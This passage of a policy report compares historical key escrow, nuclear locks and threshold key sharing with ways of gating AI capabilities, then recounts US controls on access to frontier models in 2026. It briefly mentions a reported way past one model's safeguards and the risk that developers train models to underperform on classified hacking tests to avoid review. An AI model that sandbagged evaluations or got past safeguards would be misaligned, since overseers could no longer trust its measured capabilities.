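|---|---|---|
| Permission on the developer's server | A user's login | Yes, within moments |
| Password trained into a served model | The password | Yes, but the developer has to retrain the model |
| Removable module on a server | A user's permission to switch it on | Yes, within moments |
| Removable module on a laboratory's computer | The module | No |
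| Secret rearrangement of published weights | The list of swaps | No |
| Encrypted weights | The decryption key | Not for anyone who already has the encrypted file |
| Secure enclave | Readable weights | No, though the agency can refuse to send that machine anything more |
| Chip licence | The authority's signing key | Only on chips that the authority can update |

An expiry date doesn't help with published weights, because some machine has to enforce it, and an attacker can run the model on a machine that doesn't.

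### The Clipper chip

The best-known attempt by a government to hold keys for the public began in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so it persuaded AT&T to switch to a new chip called Clipper, whose encryption the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. The government also agreed to buy a large number of the devices at over $1,000 each. This account comes from *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) by Matt Blaze, who worked in AT&T's research laboratory at the time.

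The government announced Clipper in April 1993. The plan relied on key escrow, which means depositing copies of keys with a third party so that an authority can use them. A wiretap would work like this:

1. Two phones agree on a fresh 80-bit key for the call, the session key.
2. The caller's chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its unit key, a secret that belongs to that one chip. It adds the chip's 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors. It then encrypts all 128 bits with a family key that every Clipper chip shares. The result is the Law Enforcement Access Field.
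3. The caller's phone sends this field ahead of the conversation. The other phone's chip won't decrypt anything until it has received a valid field.
4. Police with legal authority record the call, open the field with the family key and read the serial number.
5. They send the serial number to two escrow agencies, each of which returns half of the unit key. The police combine the halves, decrypt the session key and listen to the call.

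One of the agencies was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. Each half was 80 bits long, not a 40-bit piece of the key. The police compared the halves bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed, so 1011 and 0110 would give 1101. If one half is random, neither agency can learn anything about the key from its own half.

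The weak point was the check in the third step. The receiving chip doesn't have the caller's unit key, so it can't check whether the field contains the session key. It can only test the checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. Blaze (1994) showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Each test on his prototype card took about 38 milliseconds, so finding a string that passed would take about 42 minutes on average. The receiving chip would accept that string, but police who opened it would find only random numbers.

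A delay of 42 minutes makes the trick useless for a phone call, but someone encrypting a file or an email might accept it. With 60 cards working in parallel, the search would take less than 45 seconds. Two cooperating users could avoid sending the field at all. These methods blocked the government's access but left the encryption working, so they didn't let anyone read a stranger's messages.

Blaze considered several repairs. A longer checksum, of 32 or 64 bits, would make the search hopeless, but fitting it in would probably mean redesigning much of the system. The chip could shut down after too many wrong fields, but then anyone able to add noise to the line could disable somebody else's phone. More fundamentally, he pointed out that once the devices were on sale, the government could do little to protect its access, because the people using them had no reason to help.

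NIST (1994) replied that Clipper had met its basic objective of secure communication that still allowed lawful wiretaps, and that private use was voluntary. But a voluntary scheme also lets criminals use other encryption. Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* describes attacks on Clipper and several rival designs. *Applied Cryptography* explains how a caller could send another person's access field, so that the police record would point to the wrong phone. A record of key use is weak evidence in court if people can forge entries in it.

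AT&T was the only company that produced a full product based on the scheme. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the scheme's end, but that it would have failed anyway. Encryption software was becoming almost free, while Clipper required a special chip, and a growing database of keys would have attracted thieves. The government tried several successors under the name "key recovery", then gave up and relaxed its export rules on strong encryption around 2000.

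Police wiretaps still worked in 2010, when federal statistics listed 3,194 of them. Investigators encountered encryption in six, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Encrypted messaging has become far more common since then, so this shows only that the predictions of the early 1990s were wrong for the time.

The economic lesson is the one that applies most directly to AI. Customers could avoid Clipper by using other encryption, just as users who dislike a locked model can download an unlocked one. In hacking skills, the unlocked model may be only a few months behind the locked one.

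### Why quick access makes a key hard to protect

In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Abelson, Anderson, Blaze and eight other cryptographers and security researchers examined the proposals that followed Clipper. They argue that, whatever the design, the main difficulty is the governments' requirement that a key stay secret for years but be ready at any moment. Commerce Department rules gave key-holders two hours, day or night, to answer a request, and more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might send one. In that time the staff had to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then find the key, send it securely and record what they had done. They might not have time to investigate a suspicious request.

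An attacker who stole an officer's signing key could also forge requests for many other keys. An insider could betray the system out of greed or under blackmail, and a central store of keys is worth far more effort to an attacker than one person's messages. Splitting each key between agencies reduces the risk, but Abelson and colleagues estimate that splitting it in half at least doubles the key-holders' costs. Someone also has to rejoin the halves to use the key, and a thief can try to steal it then.

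The dispute returned in 2015, after FBI Director James Comey and British Prime Minister David Cameron called for access to encrypted data. Comey said the FBI wanted a "front door", with court orders and clear rules, and that companies should design access in from the start. Cameron argued that the government should be able to access any form of communication with a warrant signed by the home secretary.

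Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), a larger group that included most of the same people, answered them in *Keys under doormats*. The group points out that rapid access makes it impractical to keep keys offline or split them among several holders, which is how engineers would normally protect something so valuable. Many services also now delete each session key after use, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages, but escrow would need a key that lasts. The group also asks who would hold the keys for a British-made app with users in China.

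Comey's reply addresses who may lawfully use the key, but not the risk that someone steals it. The cryptographers' case is also limited. They had no detailed proposal to test, which they complained about, so they argued from general principles and past failures and didn't prove that every possible scheme must fail.

Some of their objections are weaker for a capability key. A vaccine laboratory can usually wait a week for access. It also knows it has asked for access, whereas police want to read messages without the owner's knowledge. The agency would deal with perhaps hundreds of laboratories instead of millions of phone users, and it could keep the key offline, split it and investigate anything suspicious. A bank under attack needs access much faster, so a key to hacking skills would be harder to protect than a key to virology.

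The objection about borders applies fully here. A French hospital might not want to depend on an American or British agency. A leak could also be worse than it is with messages. People whose messages leak can use new keys for later ones, but a stolen capability is just as useful to the thief a year later.

### Britain's order to Apple

A government can also control access without holding a key, by ordering a company to keep one. Britain did this to Apple in January 2025 with a secret order called a technical capability notice. Apple offered an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the encryption keys for iCloud storage on users' own devices, so Apple can't read the data even if a court orders it to (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Without the feature, Apple holds the keys to backups, photos and notes (IBTimes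 UK, *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*).

Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025 instead of building a way round it. The notice covered iCloud users everywhere, according to a tribunal document described in Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. That document rested on assumed facts, which let the tribunal hear arguments without confirming that the notice existed. The notice didn't by itself allow mass surveillance, because police and intelligence services would still have needed warrants for particular people or investigations.

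The British government argued that it needed access to protect national security and fight crime. American officials objected because the order could expose Americans' data, and President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China. Britain then issued a new notice limited to British users, and the tribunal dismissed Apple's first case on 6 October 2025, as Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports.

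Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026. It became public when the tribunal notified Liberty (2026) and Privacy International, two campaign groups with their own case. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple claims, among other things, that the law doesn't let Britain order interception abroad or dictate which security features a company offers.

For almost two years the government refused to say whether any notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, had decided in April 2025 not to keep the bare details of the case secret, after ten media organisations and five members of the US Congress pressed for openness. In the tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), three judges confirmed on 19 November that the government had given Apple a notice. They found the government hadn't shown that admitting this would harm national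 security.

The government responded that Apple has lawfully helped police and intelligence agencies for several years, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. The ruling doesn't cancel the notice or reveal its contents. Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in Britain. A final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

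Apple could resist because it had designed its system so that it held no key. The developer of a served model can't do the same, because it runs the model and can always change who has access to which capabilities. A government with a similar power over AI developers would not need a key to decide who uses a capability, and the public might not find out for years.

### Intruders in the wiretap systems

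Phone companies have long built in ways for police to listen to calls, and other people have used them. Abelson and colleagues describe two cases. In Greece, unknown intruders used the wiretap functions in a Vodafone telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. The functions had arrived with a software upgrade. Vodafone hadn't bought them, so it lacked the auditing tools that went with them. The surveillance was discovered only because some text messages didn't reach their recipients. In Italy, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled wiretaps on about 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.

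A much larger intrusion became public in October 2024. Hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American phone companies. A 1994 law requires such companies to make their networks ready for court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. The hackers had also obtained private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The White House later said that nine American companies were affected. Officials advised people at particular risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

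Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence against building wiretap systems than the Greek case, because public accounts don't establish that the hackers got in through those systems. But information about wiretaps is valuable in itself, because a foreign intelligence service can use it to learn which of its people the police are watching. Similarly, a thief could use the health agency's list of approved laboratories and their machines to find where the virology module is held.

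### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps anyone without the code from arming it. President Kennedy ordered such locks in June 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Allied forces would have fired some of those weapons in a war, and the weapons sat close to allied aircraft and crews in peacetime. The lock let the United States keep control of a weapon that someone else could physically reach. The health agency wants roughly the same kind of control when it sends an encrypted module to a laboratory.

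Entering the code only lets the crew carry out the remaining steps, such as arming and launching the weapon. Early locks used short codes, while later ones take codes of up to 12 digits and stop working after a limited number of wrong attempts. A crew about to be overrun can also disable some weapons.

Soldiers also guard the weapon, because the explosives and plutonium are still inside when it is locked. Thieves with enough time, tools and knowledge might bypass the lock, or take the weapon apart and use the plutonium in another one. Designers put the lock deep inside the weapon to make this slow, and the guards keep anyone from having enough time to do it.

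A nuclear weapon must always work when a proper order comes and never go off without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Using longer codes and requiring more people to agree make it harder to set off a weapon without a proper order, but each adds a way for the weapon to fail when a president wants to use it.

The military has often worried more about nuclear weapons failing to fire when ordered than about someone firing them without authorization. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Strategic Air Command set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that a missing code wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Britain's missile submarines don't need a code from London to fire, because an attack might destroy London before anyone could send it. Britain relies on the crew's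 discipline and requires several people to act together.

For a capability key, "never" means that no unapproved person can use it, and "always" means that a hospital's security team can get help during an attack. An agency could fully meet the first demand by approving nobody, but then the hospital's team would get no help.

The comparison with weapons fails once people can copy the model file. An army can discover that a bomb is missing by counting its stock, but a count won't reveal a copied model because the original is still there. A weapon's lock can stop accepting codes after a few wrong attempts. That limit doesn't stop someone who has the weights, because they can try each guess on a fresh copy. If a code leaks, technicians can change it on every weapon, but they can't reach every copy of an open-weight model. Whoever has a model file can also use it repeatedly, whereas a bomb explodes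 only once.

Locked nuclear weapons are a better comparison for a served model, because the developer knows which machines hold the weights and can post guards. An enclave in someone else's laboratory is an intermediate case, because it has a built-in lock as the weapons do but lacks the agency's guards.

### Splitting the key among several holders

Clipper's two agencies had to act together, so a thief needed both halves of a unit key. But a fire at either agency could also have made the key unusable. Threshold sharing avoids this. An agency gives shares of the key to several holders and sets how many of them, the threshold, must combine their shares to recover it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three holders can recover the key, but two learn nothing about it.

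The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points don't determine a quadratic curve but three do. Suppose the key is the number 42. The agency picks two other numbers at random, say 5 and 3, and forms the curve

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 5*x* + 3*x*²

The holders get the values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. The key is the value at *x* = 0, which nobody gets. The first three holders can find it by calculating

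3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42

Any other three holders can recover the key the same way, using different multipliers. Two holders can't, because every possible key fits some quadratic curve through their two points. In practice, the software does the arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, like hours on a clock, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

Now suppose that a thief has a probability *p* of stealing each share, independently of the others. The thief gets the key by stealing three, four or five of them, which happens with probability

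10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. If *p* is 5%, the result is about 0.12%. The same formula gives the chance that the agency can't use its own key, which happens when three or more holders are unavailable. If each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, that chance is about 0.86%.

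| Who has to take part | Thief gets the key | Agency can't use the key |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two holders, as with Clipper | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

The rows with five holders show the always/never dilemma. Requiring all five makes theft almost impossible but leaves the agency without access 40% of the time. A threshold of three does well on both theft and access, and better than the Clipper arrangement on each.

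If a thief steals one share, the agency can draw a new curve through the same key and hand out new shares, which won't work with the stolen one. The holders must also destroy their old shares, because any three of those would still reveal the key.

This protection has a gap when the key is used, as the cryptographers noticed in 1997. When three holders combine their shares on one computer, that computer has the whole key. Newer methods let each holder do part of a decryption or signature separately, so the key never exists in one place. These methods work well for signing permissions, but they can't protect a virology module once a laboratory has a readable copy.

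The percentages also depend on the holders being independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single event, such as a flaw in software that all the holders use, exposes all five shares. The chance of the key being exposed then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A power cut or a government shutdown could also make all five shares unavailable at the same time.

Five agencies of one government may have different buildings and passwords but answer to the same president. If that president orders all of them to release the key, the threshold offers little protection. The disputes over access decisions in 2026 have made this risk less hypothetical. Giving shares to a court or an allied government would make such an order harder to carry out, but those holders would also need trained staff on call and might refuse a request that the vaccine laboratory badly needs approved.

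## United States control of model access in 2026 and the political pressures on it

In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use some of the most capable AI models. It relied on an export-control order and a series of requests, which the developers enforced on their own servers, and it held no cryptographic key to any of the models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, after weeks of argument inside the administration about how strict it should be. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported in May that officials might ask for access to new models 90 days before their public release. Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive in AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

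The final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary process:

1. Several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
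3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the first partners get access, so the public may wait much longer. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at finding software flaws but dangerously good at virology wouldn't qualify.

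Trump's order states that nothing in this process authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models. But it leaves intact all agency powers under other laws and gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, after Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter didn't specify the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut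 off both models for everyone.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because Commerce privately informs one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about specific customers in China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

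On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter gave no such exemption for Fable 5. For a few days, selected organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, was unavailable to the public.

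Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). *Anthropic Export Controls*, from the little-known news site The AZB, reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on security for future models and to report malicious use. It also reported that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again, the most important detail, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) supports this.

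### GPT-5.6 and the list of approved partners

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House's cybersecurity and science offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

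About 20 companies got access the next day. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described this more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Officials had a veto only if they could remove companies from the list of partners, rather than just receive it. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

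On 17 July CNBC reported that officials, rather than the developers, were now deciding who got early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reported that under a programme called Gold Eagle, a central government body would have to approve partners before a company included them in a launch. This would apply to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and to Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. The White House called participation voluntary, but *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) notes that CNBC's sources disagreed. CNBC's report relies on anonymous sources, so the evidence for a formal veto is weak. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company may be free to refuse but have good reason to think that refusing would leave it worse off.

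### The unpublished August framework

On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still secret in mid-October.

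What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives these details:

- The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once developers have released them.
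- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, few employees can reach them, and logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

The security terms are sensible because a model under review is an obvious target for theft. Submitting a nearly finished model also makes the tests more informative, although later training or better software could still raise its abilities. The missing definitions are a bigger problem, because a developer that can't tell whether its model is covered can't plan for the review, and officials can include or exclude almost any advanced model.

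### The autumn accord and task force

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord calls for risk assessments, outside reviews and internal checks on how models behave. Signing was voluntary, and the accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

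Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement listed no powers for it. The task force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to report on the risks of AI and the government's role. Its charter includes improving responses to incidents under existing law, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton has said the government must be the "cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports.

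On 3 December officials met the six companies to set dates. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures concern how companies supervise their models and leave open who may use a restricted capability.

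### The legal power that worked like a key

| Date in 2026 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Voluntary review of new models | Executive order |
| 12 June | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control law |
| 26 June | Exemption for approved users of Mythos 5 | Export-control law |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 starts with about 20 companies | Request |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the licence requirement | Export-control law |
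| July | Officials reportedly approve partners for new models | None stated |
| 4 August | Framework shown to companies | Voluntary agreement |
| 29 September | Accord on safety controls | Voluntary agreement |

Only the export-control licence had legal force over access. It worked like a permission, in that the government decided who could use the models and Anthropic enforced that decision on its servers.

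The June letter was a very crude way to restrict one capability. Commerce was worried about hacking, but the letter covered both models entirely, so users abroad also lost harmless uses such as help with French grammar. Americans lost access as well, although the letter didn't restrict them. The exemption of 26 June was much closer to a key, because it gave organisations that defend critical infrastructure access to the version with fewer cybersecurity safeguards. A well-designed scheme would do roughly the same.

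The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June letter also made the later requests harder to refuse, because companies had watched Anthropic lose its two best models. This is plausible, but fear of a similar letter can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic shut its models off.

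### Favouring or punishing companies

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government when the June letter arrived. According to Just Security, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. That designation is meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. According to The AZB, the two sides had disagreed over the use of AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to federal court.

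Some observers therefore suspected that Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce treated only Anthropic's models this way, and suggested that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company had to do about it.

There is evidence against the suspicion. Amazon's report gave officials a specific reason to act, Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, and the White House soon restricted a model from OpenAI, which had signed a contract for classified military work. Officials gave Anthropic an order but only made a request of OpenAI, which may have been because Fable 5 was already public and it was too late to ask for a limited launch. It isn't possible to tell from the public record whether the earlier dispute made officials quicker to issue an order.

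The Center for American Progress is more concerned that a president could abuse the same powers. In one of its hypothetical examples, a president gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democratic National Committee. In another, he delays one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps from a firm his family had invested in. The think tank accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects that outsiders couldn't tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one.

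Favouritism can also arise without bad intentions. According to Axios, the companies that saw the August framework were mostly the largest, and many with less advanced systems will probably remain outside it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) criticises this arrangement. A small company that later builds a very capable model will have to satisfy rules that it has never read and that its competitors helped to discuss.

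### Secrecy

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its tests of models' hacking ability, developers could train models to do badly on them and avoid review. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, raised a similar worry about companies gaming benchmarks. Detailed results could also tell attackers which models are worth stealing and which flaws those models can find.

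But that doesn't explain why the rules themselves are secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that export controls have long used published thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor performance. A company could work out whether it needed a licence without learning how the government assessed the threat. She suggests doing the same for AI by publishing the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keeping the test questions classified.

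Choosing a good threshold would still be hard. Earlier rules and bills based theirs on the amount of computing used in a training run, often 10²⁶ operations, because a developer knows that figure in advance. However, De Mooy notes that companies can stay just under such a limit, that more efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and that later training can make a model more capable at little cost. She would use any published number only to decide which models to examine more closely.

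The administration has moved toward secrecy. Days after the June order, it reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments, according to De Mooy. CAISI did later publish results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for the framework, as Stan reports, and several senators have asked the administration for information about it. Secrecy also weakens the government's own case, because if the reviews have caught serious problems, outsiders can't give it credit for catching them.

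### Allies and foreign users

The June letter restricted access by nationality, so it treated a British hospital the same as a Russian intelligence officer. It also covered foreign nationals living in the United States who weren't permanent residents. By early July the administration was still blocking some allies from the most capable models, according to Axios.

The European Union wanted Mythos and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. EU spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU was discussing access with Anthropic but wouldn't negotiate over its own laws. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for trusted partners to help design the controls so that countries could apply similar standards. This would also make it easier to verify users, because a French agency is better placed than an American one to check a French hospital's credentials.

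Trump answered that the United States is far ahead and that Europe has fallen behind through its own choices. A better argument for caution is that each additional country means more people with access, more institutions to check, and another government that could order a local organisation to hand over what it gets. But the policy was never a complete ban, and Anthropic and the administration continued with the planned expansion of Glasswing to other countries.

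The controls also conflicted with a programme Trump created in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and software (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Foreign buyers now know that Washington can switch off part of the package without warning.

Some governments are responding by reducing their dependence on American models. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed "tech sovereignty" but recognised that they couldn't ignore the best American models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that could gain from such a shift, told Axios that governments would use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Every cut-off gives foreign users another reason to look for alternatives, and Clipper failed partly because its intended users had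 alternatives.

### Commercial pressure to release

A company earns little from a model while waiting for approval, and competitors may overtake it. Before GPT-5.6's limited release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped a broad release would follow a couple of weeks later. The company then called the arrangement a short-term step that shouldn't become "the long-term default". It argued that the restrictions kept good tools from security defenders and ordinary customers.

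The restrictions also worried investors. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called them "hugely bearish", meaning that investors would probably value AI companies lower if officials could delay their best products. This mattered a great deal to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It also puts pressure on the key-holder, because an administration that wants a strong stock market has a reason to finish a review early, regardless of the test results.

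Some people in the industry supported a role for the government. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, told Axios he supports clear regulation but finds it hard to build a business when the rules keep changing. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought the government's involvement was important if it could balance safety with broad access.

The delays were short, about 12 days for GPT-5.6 and 19 for Fable 5. For a company that spends months testing a model, a fixed 30-day review would be inconvenient but manageable. A sudden shutdown is much more damaging, especially for customers. De Mooy points to universities, hospitals and banks that learned in June that the government could cut off an important supplier with no published criteria for restoring access.

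### Competition with Chinese open-weight models

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticised the restrictions from the right. He wrote that Trump had been correct in 2025 to try to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and that the country would deviate from that strategy "at our peril". He was concerned that American companies would have to wait for officials while Chinese companies would not.

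The August framework doesn't solve this, because it covers only closed models whose developers volunteer. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models like Kimi K3. Former Biden adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that leaving out open models could help Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more worried about a few closed American companies dominating the market than about Chinese competition.

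Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models. One proposal would have let American companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would have put the models' developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. Such rules might keep Chinese models out of American hospitals and banks, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the weights.

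Clayton used the same rivalry to defend the administration's overall approach. According to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House* (2026), he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because leading the field would make it easier for the United States to deal with dangers from its adversaries. On that view, a short restriction can be worthwhile if American defenders use the time, but a long one gives up the lead that makes the restriction useful. Because open-weight models are only months behind in hacking, this is a strong argument for keeping reviews short, but a weaker one against having them at all, since competitors can't download a closed model that is still being tested.

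### Agencies that want the capability for themselves

The National Security Agency (NSA) protects government systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from the hacking capability it helps to restrict. A health agency that controls a virology model, by contrast, probably has little use for a weapon. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the government may get a month with each model before other trusted partners do.

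An agency could use that month to find serious flaws in widely used software and keep some of them secret for its own operations. The National Security Agency had kept a Windows flaw secret and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to spread across the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

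By contrast, one part of the June order requires officials to help get covered models, where appropriate, to state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Other parts create a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws, set priorities and distribute fixes, and let developers attach conditions on confidentiality and use when they give the government a model. Whether these provisions work depends on details that the administration hasn't published, such as whether an agency must report every flaw it finds during a review.

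The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department concerned a related problem. A developer can refuse certain uses even when the customer is the government, which gives the public some protection from a key-holder that wants the capability for surveillance or weapons. But many people would object to a private company deciding how an elected government may defend the country. The company will find it harder to refuse if officials can also decide whether it may sell its next model.

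### Is answering a question an export?

Commerce based the June letter on two legal powers, neither of which was clearly written for chatbots. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

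The first difficulty is that users of Fable 5 receive its answers, not the model itself. The export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But Commerce has usually taken "release" to mean handing over something that reveals how the technology works, such as source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce's 2016 rules don't count potential access alone as a release. Commerce also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export, according to Mayer Brown.

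The government has two possible answers. The first is that access to a model can amount to handing over the technology, because access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because people can also reverse-engineer finished software into something like its source code, yet the rules exclude finished software from deemed exports. The second, raised as a possibility by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a model's individual reply could itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to build a controlled item. That might cover a detailed exploit, but the letter restricted all replies, including ones that wouldn't qualify, such as a grammar lesson.

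The military intelligence regulation fits even less well, because it names particular countries and the letter covered every country. Commerce could still reasonably fear that a foreign intelligence service would use Mythos 5 for hacking. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the letter expanded export-control law from transfers of technology to the use of a model.

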